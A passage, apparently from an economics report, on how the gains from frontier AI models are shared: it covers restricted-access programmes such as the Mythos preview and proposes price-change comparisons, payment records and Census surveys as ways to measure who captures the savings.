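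Direct evidence of how a public frontier programme would allocate access is scarce, because no government has run one that had to serve the public. The closest example is the Mythos preview, which put safety first and gave access to selected organisations that protect widely used software. Hospitals and factories benefited mainly because the software they already used became safer. This is a good way to distribute defence against hackers, but it is weak evidence of how a programme would allocate a general assistant that every sector wanted.

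### The data that would show who gains

To see who captures the value, researchers would need to follow one task through the whole supply chain. For a hospital's note-writing tool, they could compare what the hospital pays for the tool, what the software company pays for the model, what the computing costs, and what the time saved is worth. A hospital could measure the value of the time saved fairly well by introducing the tool in randomly chosen wards.

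Anthropic cut the price of comparable ability in September, and Google planned to raise a price in December. To find out who keeps the savings when models get cheaper, economists could compare the prices of tools built on each company's models before and after those dates. If hospitals and banks soon paid less for the tools after the cut, competition was making application companies pass on the savings. If hospitals and banks paid more after the increase but no less after the cut, application companies had enough market power to keep the savings and pass on the costs.

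Ramp could use its payment records to count how many businesses leave a supplier rather than add another. The Census Bureau could ask which models a business uses and whether it runs them on its own machines, which would give the first representative estimate of open-weight use by sector. Evidence on restricted models would have to come from the developers, who could publish how many organisations apply for access, how many they reject, how many of those rejected compete with the developer's own products, and how long each decision takes.
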